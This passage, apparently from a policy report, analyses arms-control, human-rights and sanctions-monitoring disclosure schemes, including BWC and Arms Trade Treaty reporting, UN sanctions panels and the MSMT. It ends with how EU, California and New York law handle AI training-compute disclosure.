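A panel of experts chooses whom to write to, so the recipient of a letter can infer that somebody is suspicious, or at least curious. In a standing disclosure scheme, every member files the same kind of declaration by the same date each year, whether or not anyone suspects it. Members know the questions in advance and can prepare their answers. Silence is also easier to interpret, because readers can see how many others in the same position managed to file.

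### Voluntary schemes and unenforced duties

Some of these schemes are voluntary in law, so a party that files nothing breaks no rule. Others are required by treaty, but nobody can punish a member that fails to report.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about each other's laboratories. These reports, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), now cover laboratories and biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks, publication of research, national laws, past weapons work and vaccine factories. The convention's articles do not require them, and later conferences have only urged members to file. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of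 Bacteriological* (2025), a record 113 members filed in 2024, and 108 had done so by 12 September 2025.

The Arms Trade Treaty legally requires its members to report their arms imports and exports by 31 May each year. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation by the treaty's secretariat, shows that 70 of the 115 members that owed a report for 2025 had sent one by late August 2026. The older UN Register of Conventional Arms asks all UN members for similar information, but reporting is voluntary.

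CDP is a non-profit that sends companies an environmental questionnaire on behalf of investors and large customers. Companies have no legal duty to CDP to answer it.

| Scheme | Legal duty to report | Latest count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC reports filed in 2024 | No | 113 of 187 members | 60% |
| Arms Trade Treaty reports for 2025 | Yes | 70 of 115 members | 61% |
| UN Register reports for 2025 | No | 72 of 193 UN members | 37% |
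| CDP disclosures in 2025 | No | About 22,100 companies | n/a |

The arms treaty has a much higher reporting rate than the UN Register, but the legal duty may not be the reason. Governments chose whether to join the treaty, and those that joined were probably already more willing to publish their arms sales. The voluntary biological reports have about the same reporting rate as the binding arms reports. That may be partly because arms sales are a more sensitive subject, but a duty without a penalty still seems to add less than its drafters might have hoped.

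Apart from a drop after the first year, most of the decline in the arms treaty's annual reporting rate comes from the way the secretariat counts. The Stimson Center's *Understanding ATT Reporting Challenges* describes a steady decrease, and members have now sent 87% of the reports they owed for 2015, 72% of those for 2023 and 61% of those for 2025. But these totals include late reports, which have had more time to arrive for the older years. Nijs also gives the rate at the first annual conference after each deadline, which is a fairer comparison. That rate fell from 72% for 2015 to 63% for 2016 and has since stayed between 54% and 64%. The rate for 2023 was 57% at that stage and rose by 15 points over the next two years.

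CDP's total of disclosing companies does not give a response rate because it does not show how many companies were asked. ESG Today's *CDP Reports 70% Jump in Companies Awarded Top Sustainability Reporting Scores* reports that more than 270 large buyers asked about 45,000 suppliers for environmental data through CDP in 2025. At most roughly half of those suppliers answered, even assuming that every company that disclosed that year was one of them.

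### Making a report easier to file

With a standard template, filers don't have to work out what to include. They can use last year's report as a draft for this year's, and readers can compare members' reports line by line. Members used the treaty's current template for 55 of the 70 arms reports for 2025. The treaty's online form has been less popular; members used it for 13 reports for 2018 and 6 for 2025.

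Templates also go out of date. BWC members have not made a major change to their forms since 1991, and they answer some of the questions differently. Any revision needs consensus. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the members negotiating changes in August 2026 were still discussing how to handle proposals to update the forms. Russia wanted them to consider its proposal on military laboratories overseas. The group scheduled its final session for December 2026.

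A named contact point directs requests to an official whose job is to answer them, so they don't get lost between a mission and a ministry, as the Libya panel's letters did. BWC members agreed in 2006 that each should name one. By September 2025, 18 of the convention's 19 members in the Middle East region had done so, and 12 of those 18 had filed in at least three of the previous five years. So had the United Arab Emirates, the only one of the 19 without a contact point. Having a contact point probably helps, but it does not ensure regular reporting.

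The contact points offered some reasons. In the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), a transcript of a meeting in Geneva, the head of the BWC support unit described a poll of about 60 participants at a workshop for contact points. It found that 42% had worked on the reports for only one or two years, and a third needed more than two weeks to prepare one. He also said that in many countries the contact point had no legal authority to demand information from the people who held it. Without that authority, an official who asks a military laboratory for figures cannot compel an answer, much like a panel of experts writing to a shipping company.

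Members that lack capacity can ask the unit for help, such as a presentation, a workshop or comments on a draft. The unit concentrates on members that have never filed or have filed irregularly. Between 2022 and August 2025 it trained 1,888 people from 145 member states. The number of members that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35. Nine filed for the first time in the first eight months of 2025, compared with one in all of 2020.

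This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the training worked. Members had to request it, so those that attended may already have decided to report. The simpler electronic platform that the unit introduced in 2024 may also have helped. Three quarters of all members received training, which leaves few untrained members for comparison.

Some schemes offer confidentiality to encourage full reports from parties that would otherwise file nothing or leave out the sensitive parts. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention can make their reports public or restrict them to other members, and in 2025 about 65% restricted theirs. Among arms reports, the share that members kept from the public rose from 8% for 2015 to 35% for 2020, and was 30% for 2025. Only about 50 members have published a report for 2025, roughly as many as for 2015, although almost twice as many owed one. Some late reports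 for 2025 will still come in. Some governments that kept their reports confidential might have sent nothing without that option, but nobody knows how many.

### Making it costlier not to file

A public list of who filed lets other members, journalists and voters put pressure on those that did not. When the Security Council's working group on sanctions considered states' reports in 2006, it noted that annual reports then listed only the states that had filed. It proposed publicizing each state's filing and encouraging the rest to file.

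Diplomats can more easily agree to praise members that file reports than to blame those that don't. But a list of filers makes it easy to overlook the others, the same mistake that many players made in the laboratory game about silence. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's public web page, *CBM Report Submissions*, lists the members that have reported and links to the reports they allow outsiders to read. To find the members that have not reported, readers have to compare it with a list of all 189. A table of every member, with a blank beside those that filed nothing, would be more useful and just as easy to produce.

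Governments also pay attention to whether their neighbours report. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) studied reports to the Committee Against Torture, the independent experts who monitor the UN's torture convention, and found that a government was substantially more likely to report if others in its region did. A list arranged by region would make it easy for governments to compare themselves with their neighbours.

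CDP has gone further by giving an F to companies that do not answer, which is easier to notice than a missing entry in a list. In 2022 it gave an F to more than 29,500 companies, together worth at least $24.5 trillion, according to Insurance Journal's *‘Far Too Many’ Companies Fail to Disclose Environmental Data, CDP Shows* (2022). But companies that answered with too little information also received an F, so the grade did not show which companies had responded at all.

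Investors also write to individual companies that have not disclosed. According to CDP's *Non-Disclosure Campaign*, companies that investors approach directly are more than twice as likely to respond, and 1,314 companies disclosed for the first time in the 2025 campaign. The first figure comes from CDP's own analysis of earlier campaigns and would overstate the effect if investors tended to pick companies already close to disclosing. Still, some effect is likely, because a letter from a large shareholder is difficult to ignore.

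A committee can also examine a state that has sent no report. The Convention Against Torture requires a first report within a year of joining and another at least every four years. By the end of 2017, 25 of its 162 member states had never sent a first report, and Somalia's was 26 years late. The Committee Against Torture has begun reviewing such states without a report.

When a UN committee can review a government that has not submitted a report, the government loses the main advantage of silence, which is that the committee has nothing to discuss. The committee can ask rights groups and other UN experts for evidence and publish recommendations based on what they supply. A government that expects this must either give its own account or leave the subject to its critics. This should persuade some governments to report, though one that cares little about the committee's opinion may still say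 nothing. The procedure also depends on other people having the evidence. A rights group can interview former prisoners, but it would have much more trouble finding out what a military laboratory did.

Voluntary disclosure schemes can encourage answers by reserving some benefits for parties that file. CDP put 877 companies on its A list in 2025, and a company can show that grade to investors. A supplier that ignores an important customer's request to disclose through CDP may worry about its next contract. These incentives give CDP some of the leverage it lacks in law, though a supplier with many other customers has less to fear.

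The biological convention's support unit offers training first to members that have not filed, which is almost the opposite of making a benefit conditional on filing. Although this in theory rewards members for not filing, a few days of training are a poor reason to hold back a report, and the unit is right to help those that struggle most. A conditional benefit works better for parties that could easily file but see no reason to.

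### How accurate the reports are

The biological reports, the arms reports and CDP's questionnaire offer little assurance that the answers are true. The head of the BWC support unit told the Geneva meeting that CBMs were "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" and were not designed to assess compliance. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, describe a lack of analysis of submitted reports and concerns about whether the reports are complete and accurate.

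Members seldom read each other's reports. In the workshop poll, 29% of respondents said they never did, 30% hardly ever, 34% sometimes and only 7% regularly. A mistake in a restricted report can therefore go uncorrected for years, because outsiders have no access to these reports and the governments that do have access seldom read them. Still, 77% of respondents saw value in discussing the reports together.

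If one member sells tanks to another, the sale should appear in both governments' arms reports, so a reader can check one against the other. This works only if both governments file and publish their reports. By August 2026, about 49 of the 115 members that owed a report for 2025 had done so, or 43%. If sales were spread evenly among members, a reader could compare both sides of only about 18% of them (0.43 × 0.43). The true share may be higher, since large exporters account for more of the sales and may also be more likely to publish. Even then, a match would show only that the two governments had reported the same thing.

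CDP grades companies on what they disclose. Unless somebody checks the answers, a company that admits to gaps in its data may get a lower grade than one that fills them with confident guesses. The grade is therefore better evidence of how fully a company answered than of how much it pollutes.

### Whether self-reporting improves conduct

A report might still be worth having if producing and defending it changed how a government behaved. After a government sends its report under the torture convention, the committee questions its representatives in person and publishes recommendations. Creamer and Simmons used data on 154 member states from 1988 to 2014 to test whether governments that went through this process more often treated people better afterwards.

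Simply comparing countries could mislead, because governments that take part may already be the kind that improve. Past conduct also affects whether a government reports, while past reviews may affect its conduct. The researchers dealt with this in two steps:

1. For each country and year, they estimated the probability of a review from its wealth, population, institutions, human rights record, treaty commitments and earlier reviews.
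2. They gave more weight to cases that this estimate made unlikely, then compared human rights scores two years after the review.

Suppose one country had an 80% chance of a review and another had a 20% chance, and both were reviewed. In the simplest version of the method, the first counts as 1.25 countries (1 ÷ 0.8) and the second as five (1 ÷ 0.2). The second gets more weight because few countries like it were reviewed. The researchers used an adjusted version that limits large weights. Weighting makes the reviewed and unreviewed groups more alike in the characteristics the researchers measured, but the groups may still differ in other ways.

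The human rights score measures a country's distance from the average in standard deviations. A single review raised it by 0.150, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. In estimates that account for a country's history of reviews, one additional cycle raised it by about 0.235. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when a new president was purging the leadership of the army and police.

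This is a meaningful improvement if the estimate is right, but the estimate is fairly sensitive to hidden differences between countries. The result would lose significance at the usual 5% level if unobserved factors had already made reviewed countries better by 0.1, only about two-fifths of the estimated effect. Political will is hard to measure and could plausibly produce a difference of that size. The study is good evidence that repeated review is associated with better treatment, but weaker evidence that review causes the improvement.

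The researchers tested the reviews as well as the paperwork. The committee typically receives more than five alternative accounts for each government report, many of them from rights groups. These "shadow reports" contradict the government's account or fill in its gaps, and committee members use them in their questions. The researchers found signs that local media and legislators in Latin America took notice as well.

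*The Proof is in the Process*, a later article by Creamer and Simmons, sets out four ways reporting can improve conduct. Officials may come to accept the treaty's standards, governments may learn and build capacity, citizens may mobilize, and the law may develop. A government can learn something just by filling in a form, for instance if its health ministry has to find out which laboratories handle dangerous germs. But citizens cannot mobilize around reports they are not allowed to read, and members restrict access to most of the biological reports, which few people discuss. The torture study therefore gives little reason to expect similar improvements from the biological reports.

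### Whether only the innocent take part

Critics of voluntary disclosure argue that it attracts only those with nothing to hide. If they are right, a scheme could have high participation and still miss every violator.

Researchers can test fairly directly whether governments with bad records report under the torture convention, because they have separate evidence of how governments treat prisoners. Creamer and Simmons found no correlation between a government's earlier human rights record and whether it reported. Countries that never reported started with better average scores than those that did, but the reporting countries later overtook them. Governments with bad records do take part, at least when a treaty obliges them to, but this may not hold for a scheme that members are free to ignore.

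Democracies generally admitted shortcomings in their reports and responded to the committee's concerns, while autocracies often filed reports that hid abuses. New democracies were much less likely to report than other governments, but their reports were exceptionally good. The researchers suggest that these governments waited until they were ready for the political consequences. On this evidence, whether a government reports on time does not reliably show how seriously it takes the questions.

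The biological reports support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Workshops would not have been an obvious way to get more reports if guilt were the main reason for not filing. The sharp fall in the number of members that had never filed suggests that many of them lacked staff or knowledge. A few may still have had something to hide and learned at a workshop how to write a harmless report.

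The objection applies more strongly to the decision to join a scheme, and participation rates usually leave out those that never joined. Israel has not signed the biological convention, and Egypt and Syria have signed but not ratified it, so none of them lowers its 60% participation rate. A scheme that reports only on its members cannot show whether these three states have biological weapons.

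## What follows a report, and who can end the monitoring

A panel of experts that has proved a violation can do little more than publish it. The sanctions committee may then write to the government concerned or add a name to the sanctions list. A prosecutor may open a case, a bank may close an account, or a newspaper may embarrass a supplier into stopping. None of them has to act. The panel also lapses if the Security Council does not renew it, as happened when Russia vetoed the renewal of one panel in 2024 and when Russia and China vetoed the renewal of another in 2026.

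### How often a finding leads to action

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya was pessimistic about its own influence in its *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2023). It knew of only one member state that had begun legal action against people or companies that the panel had reported for breaking the arms embargo and thought eligible for sanctions. It called any deterrent effect of the sanctions "negligible". During the mandate covered by the report, the panel had found 12 arms transfers and seven cases of military training that broke the embargo.

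These numbers don't give a rate of prosecution, since a case can take years and a government may not tell the panel about it, but prosecution is clearly rare. The panel does not name the state in its summary, but the Netherlands is one possibility. In October 2022 the EU's Operation Irini seized 41 armoured vehicles from a Dutch-flagged ship bound for Benghazi, and the Dutch authorities opened a criminal investigation. The panel can take little credit for that case because it began with a seizure at sea. The investigation also deprived the panel of some evidence, because the Netherlands said it could not share more while the investigation was under way.

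The committee can act faster than a prosecutor, but all fifteen members must agree, and some of them may be named in the report. The panel considers any landing in Libya by a foreign military aircraft without the committee's approval a breach of the embargo, whatever the aircraft is carrying. In 2023 it found Russia, the United Kingdom, Italy, Türkiye and Morocco in breach on this basis, although the Moroccan flight had carried a football team to Benghazi. The panel had earlier called such cases "technical violations", but it dropped the milder term after a recommendation linked to it failed.

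The panel's questions about these flights had some effect by themselves. Britain replied that it would now report such flights to the committee, and within a few months it had reported four.

Outsiders learn little about what a committee does with the recommendations it receives. In May 2026 the Yemen committee heard from its panel and was "currently considering follow-up actions", according to the United Nations' *Security Council 2140 Committee Considers Midterm Update of Panel of Experts* (2026). The announcement does not list the recommendations, so outsiders cannot check later whether the committee acted on them.

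Even a sanctions listing may change little in practice. Mohamed Kashlaf was already on the Libya sanctions list in 2023, when the UN Panel of Experts on Libya found him directly overseeing the fuel supply from the Zawiyah refinery. Three listed men were also among those making money from smuggling and trafficking people. An asset freeze and a travel ban hurt someone who keeps money abroad much more than someone who earns it locally, as at a refinery.

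Banks and insurers seldom explain why they refuse a customer, so it is hard to tell how often a panel's report is the reason. They can also miss a business that continues under a new name. In 2021 the panel reported that the company Lancaster 6 and its associate Christian Durrant had broken the embargo in a private military operation for Haftar. Lancaster 6 had been paying to maintain an aircraft in Cyprus that was fitted to carry weapons. Another company, 8LANG, took over the payments in about October 2020, but the panel did not identify it until 2023. A bank that checked payments against the company names in the 2021 report would have missed 8LANG's. A more careful bank might have looked up 8LANG's licence, which was in Durrant's name. By 2023, all seven aircraft that the operation had sent to Libya were flying for Haftar's forces.

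The panel has also tried to treat a refusal to cooperate as a finding in itself. Falcon Wings, a company in the United Arab Emirates, supplied Haftar with business jets. Its advisers told the panel, "I cannot comply with your requests". The panel declared the company in non-compliance with paragraph 14 of the 2022 resolution, although that paragraph only "urges" cooperation. Refusing to answer is not a ground for listing, so the declaration mainly serves as a warning to Falcon Wings' customers and banks.

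Arms kept reaching Libya while the panel was monitoring the embargo. According to Lester, the panel's latest report describes continuous breaches between October 2024 and February 2026. More weapons might have arrived without the panel, but there is no way to observe what would have happened in its absence.

### How a Council member can stop a panel

A panel's mandate ends on a fixed date unless the Council renews it. The Iran sanctions committee has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* reports, and neither do the sanctions on Iran or North Korea. This makes monitoring much easier to end than the sanctions. Russia can end a panel with one vote against its renewal, but to lift the sanctions it would need a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

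Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel's mandate in March 2024, while China abstained, according to tportal's *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*. The panel closed that April after 14 years of monitoring.

A government that dislikes a panel can also refuse to approve its members. The Iran panel returned on paper in September 2025, but the Council appoints experts by consensus. In April 2026 the UN Secretariat proposed eight candidates, and China and Russia rejected them all, diplomats told The National. The panel still had no members when Russia and China ended it by vetoing its renewal on 17 September 2026, nine days before its mandate ran out.

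Jennifer Locetta, the American deputy ambassador to the UN, said after the vote that the vetoes were part of a broader effort to prevent expert monitoring. She also cited delayed or refused expert appointments for Yemen and the Central African Republic, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*. Yet Security Council Report's *Central African Republic* (2026) records that the Council had renewed the Central African mandate unanimously in July 2025. A government can therefore vote publicly for a panel and still leave it short of experts through private objections, which attract far less attention than a veto.

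Disagreements have also left the committees without chairs. Elected members of the Council usually chair them, but all fifteen members have to agree on who gets which one. By July 2026 the Council had gone longer without chairs than in any year since it began recording these appointments in 1979, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The main cause is the quarrel over Iran. But the United States, like Russia and China, has apparently also used the consensus rule to get its way, by objecting to Colombia chairing the Haiti committee.

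Cash shortages can also weaken monitoring, because panels often travel with UN peace operations. A shortage at the UN hindered those operations in 2025, according to Security Council Report's *March 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). If a mission cuts its flights, the experts may have no safe way to reach a port. The Libya panel relied on the UN mission there for logistics, and in January 2023 it planned to fly to Benghazi on the mission's aircraft. The airport authorities in Tripoli would not let the experts board, although that refusal was not due to a lack of money.

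### Whether the Iran sanctions still exist

Russia and China say they vetoed the Iran panel because it had no legal basis. Their argument goes back to 2015, when Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the Council suspended its sanctions in resolution 2231. The deal included a mechanism called snapback, which could restore the sanctions if Iran broke its commitments. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025 unless a country used snapback first. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback in August 2025.

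Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) sets out both sides. China and Russia argue that the three countries had no legal or procedural standing to use the mechanism. If they are right, resolution 2231 expired on schedule, the sanctions ended for good, the Council finished its work on Iran's nuclear programme, and the panel that the United States was asking it to renew did not exist.

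The three countries reply that the snapback was valid and that only the parts of resolution 2231 that suspended the sanctions have expired. Britain argued at a Council meeting, according to a United Nations transcript, that the process was complete by 28 September 2025, almost three weeks before the expiry date, and brought six earlier resolutions back into force. France added that the UN Secretary-General had acknowledged this, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

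Nobody disputes the dates, so the argument depends on whether the August notice was valid. The Western position is probably stronger, because most members of the Council accept it and the UN Secretariat acted on it by looking for experts. But a majority can be wrong about the law, and Russia and China have held to their reading since 2025. The Council could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, though a government that expected to lose would have little reason to request one.

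In practice, the voting rules have settled the matter. In March, June and September 2026, the Council divided the same way over Iran: 11 members voted in favour, China and Russia voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The first two votes were on whether to hold a meeting. No member can veto that procedural question, so the meetings went ahead. The September vote was on the panel, where the veto does apply, so 11 votes were not enough.

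The committee had not met once in the year after its return, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. After the veto, Washington said it would concentrate on finding the committee a chair and updating the sanctions list. This looked unpromising because China and Russia had already opposed such an update in April. By 1 October the Americans were seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026). They already had a model in the team that replaced the North Korea panel.

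### The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team

In October 2024 eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to report on breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea. The members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The team has no mandate from the Security Council.

MSMT's first report, in 2025, covered North Korea's military cooperation with Russia, and its second, that October, covered hacking and remote IT workers. Its third, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*, came out on 16 September 2026. The UN Security Council had given every country until 2019 to send home North Koreans earning income there. MSMT estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 were still working abroad in at least 17 countries. Almost all of them were in China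 and Russia, with roughly 600 to 1,300 in all the other countries combined.

| | UN panel on North Korea | MSMT |
|---|---|---|
| Who could end it | Any permanent member, at each renewal | Only the governments that run it |
| Who did the work | Experts hired by the UN, some of them Chinese and Russian | Eleven governments, all critical of North Korea |
| Where the evidence came from | Inquiries, replies from states, intelligence that governments chose to share, open sources | The members' own information and open sources |
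| Why other states might answer | The Council urged them to cooperate | They want to avoid bad publicity or please a member |

The team's biggest gain is that Russia and China cannot close it, trim its reports or reject its staff. It also gets information directly from governments with satellites and intelligence services, while a UN panel had to ask for it. But the team no longer has the Council's backing when it asks other countries for help. That may matter more in an African or Asian state that wants to stay on good terms with everyone than in Russia, where a UN panel would probably also have struggled to inspect a drone factory.

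MSMT is not obviously faster than a UN panel. The UN experts normally produced a midterm and a final report each year, while MSMT has published three reports in about two years, the third eleven months after the second. However, MSMT can choose a subject and keep working on it without having to finish before a mandate expires.

Credibility is a bigger problem. The MSMT admits that it cannot independently verify everything in the media reports it uses, but says this material "corroborates the MSMT's understanding" and supports "high confidence" in its findings. But if officials from a member government briefed the journalists, the media reports may only repeat what that government told the team. The earlier complaint that the UN panel relied on states it did not name applies even more strongly to the MSMT, because its members are states.

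MSMT puts the workers' total earnings for 2025 at between $450 million and $800 million, which is more than its wage figures suggest. It puts average wages in Russia at $7,500 a year. If every worker abroad earned that much, the total would be between about $267 million and $760 million, and workers in China often earn less. IT workers, who may earn up to $10,000 a month, could account for the difference, but only if the team included them in both estimates.

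Newspapers have been less cautious than the team. The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) put the number of workers at "around 100,000", the top of a range that starts at barely a third of that figure.

MSMT notified 35 governments before publication and gave them a chance to respond. It included only the answers that contained new and substantive information or described action the country had taken, so readers cannot tell a government that sent a bare denial from one that never replied. A one-line entry for each of the 35 would have solved this. MSMT also offered to publicize the efforts of countries that investigate or send workers home, which is a sensible reward.

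North Korea probably revealed more than it intended in its reply to the labour report, which disputed the law but did not deny that the workers are there. A foreign ministry spokesperson accused the team of branding "legal as illegal" and called North Korea's dealings with other countries legitimate rights under treaties. By contrast, North Korea called the hacking accusations pure invention. After the first report, it also called MSMT a "bogus group" with no legal standing, according to TRT World's *N Korea slams monitoring group's report on its military cooperation with Russia*.

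Like a panel, the team relies on governments to act on its findings, but its members can act without asking Russia. On 28 October 2026 the eleven states and the European Union issued a joint statement about the sanctions. *北朝鮮制裁で11か国とEUが共同声明 国連の監視役なき後のMSMT報告受け、米豪EUが指定* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the EU, Australia and the United States had that month sanctioned people and organisations involved in overseas labour, cyber activity and unlawful cooperation with Russia, the subjects of the team's three reports. The governments may well have used the reports to choose their targets, but they also supplied much of the information in the reports, so they might have acted anyway. National sanctions also bind fewer banks and companies than a UN listing would.

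The team's members do not regard it as an adequate substitute for the UN panel. In the statement they released with the labour report, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026), they urged the Council to restore the panel to its former strength.

### Why the panels were vetoed

The vetoes do not show that the panels were stopping violations. The North Korea panel was operating when the 2019 deadline for sending the country's workers home passed, and tens of thousands of them seem to have stayed abroad. A government may still dislike a report that changes nothing, because the government has to answer questions about it.

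Britain and the United States say that Russia wanted to hide its own conduct. Britain accuses Russia of using North Korean missiles in Ukraine. In an editorial published by VOA, the American government accuses Russia of breaching UN resolutions by acquiring missiles from Iran and, in January 2026, supplying Iran with attack helicopters. It also accuses Russia and China of trying to make Iran a "beholden partner".

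Both accusers are Russia's opponents, but the timing of the North Korea veto supports them. Russia had let that panel continue for 14 years. *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026), published in a newsletter strongly critical of Moscow, reports that Russia ended the panel after its experts began to document Russia's own dealings with North Korea, several of which broke the sanctions.

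Bias in the panel's work explains the timing of the veto less well. The former expert who criticised the panel's reliance on unnamed states thought the problem began in about 2017, yet Russia kept approving renewals for years after that. The criticism may have been fair, and it certainly made a veto easier to defend, but something else had changed by 2024.

Russia does not block every panel that criticises it. The Libya panel found Russia in breach of the embargo in 2023 and is still at work, perhaps because the same finding also held Britain, Italy and Türkiye in breach. Russia and China could each have vetoed the renewal of the Sudan panel in February 2025 but abstained, according to Radio Tamazuj's *UN Security Council renews Sudan sanctions panel for one year* (2025).

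The Iran veto is much weaker evidence about motives. That panel had no experts and had published nothing since its return, so there were no new findings to object to. Russia and China may have feared what it would report, as Locetta claimed, but governments that believed the sanctions had expired would have voted the same way.

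## What AI developers and cloud providers disclose about compute today

A government that wants to regulate the most capable AI models must first identify them, often before anyone has tested them. The European Union, California and New York all use compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers measure it in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). A developer whose training run passes a legal threshold takes on extra duties. But few of these laws make the developer disclose how many FLOP it used, and they require almost nothing of the cloud providers that rent out the chips.

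### Why regulators count compute

More compute has generally produced more capable models, and developers can measure compute much earlier than capability because they know roughly how many chips a training run will use, and for how long, before it starts. For example, an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, though a developer might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

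The main threshold in the EU's AI Act is based on training compute. Under *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and classify it as posing systemic risk. Its developer then has to test it for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, estimates that a training run of this size costs tens of millions, which keeps the number of such developers small.

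The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP to help identify general-purpose models. A model trained with more compute than this normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its developer must document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, so a model trained with a tenth of that compute can still face the stricter European duties.

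Compute also determines who is responsible for a modified model. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes its legal provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The original developer doesn't have to tell the company how much compute it used, so the company may have to guess the threshold.

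The number of FLOP used to train a model is an imperfect guide to its risk. Better training methods can produce the same ability with less compute, and a model may perform better if it does more computing for each answer, which the training total leaves out. The law partly allows for this, because a developer may argue that its model is harmless despite passing 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission may designate a model below that threshold as risky. The Commission must also change the threshold when technology makes it necessary. The EU's research centre, the JRC (2025), brought experts together to work on classifying models, and one of their six reports covers compute thresholds. The threshold in the law was still 10²⁵ FLOP as of July 2026.

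### What the EU requires of developers

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or after it becomes known that the model will do so, and include the information needed to show this. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The public can learn from an entry on that list that the model passed the threshold or that the Commission designated it, but not how much compute it used.

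The actual compute figure goes in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. This template comes with the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The amount of detail disclosed depends on who receives it.

| Item | The EU's AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP to at least two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
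| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days, such as 2 × 10⁵ H100 days | A range, such as 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Megawatt-hours | Megawatt-hours | Nothing |
| Compute for a sample task after training | FLOP | FLOP | Nothing |

An order of magnitude is too coarse for much checking, because a national inspector who reads "10²⁵" can't tell whether the model used slightly more than the threshold or several times as much. The AI Office gets a more precise FLOP figure, but developers need to report chip-days to only one significant figure, so 2 × 10⁵ could mean anything from 150,000 to 250,000. Developers must also describe how they measured or estimated the FLOP, which is more useful than a second decimal place if two developers count differently.

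The developer must have the information in the form ready when it puts the model on the market and keep old versions for ten years, but it gives them to the AI Office only on request. The AI Office must state the purpose of each request and ask only for what is strictly necessary. This makes the form more like records that a panel has to request than like an annual declaration under the biological weapons treaty. The AI Office could compare all developers' figures only if it asked all of them and could justify doing so.

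The public sees these figures only if the developer chooses to publish them. Signatories to the code are only "encouraged to consider" doing so, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. A developer that hasn't signed must still document its computing resources and energy use, because the law itself requires it. Some open-source developers are exempt, but not if their models pose systemic risk. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

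Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models and order changes. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million.

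### American laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties. Two require certain developers to post a framework for managing risk on their websites, and a report before they release a new model. The other two are to send the state's emergency services office assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of serious safety incidents. Whether the law covers a model depends on compute, but none of the four documents has to state how much compute a model used.

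New York's RAISE Act will be much like California's law. Its requirements for risk frameworks and release reports are identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As of December 2026, developers do not yet have to comply.

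New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes it as a record of who the company is, how to contact it and, if it is privately held, who owns it. New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires a private company to list everyone with a stake of at least 5%. The statement would help an investigator find the right person to write to, which the Libya panel had trouble doing, but it would not help the investigator check a FLOP count.

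The United States came closer to a compute declaration in September 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from companies planning or running training of more than 10²⁶ operations. The proposal also covered anyone with a tightly connected cluster able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. It rested partly on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The department had not finished the rule by then, and the rule never took effect.

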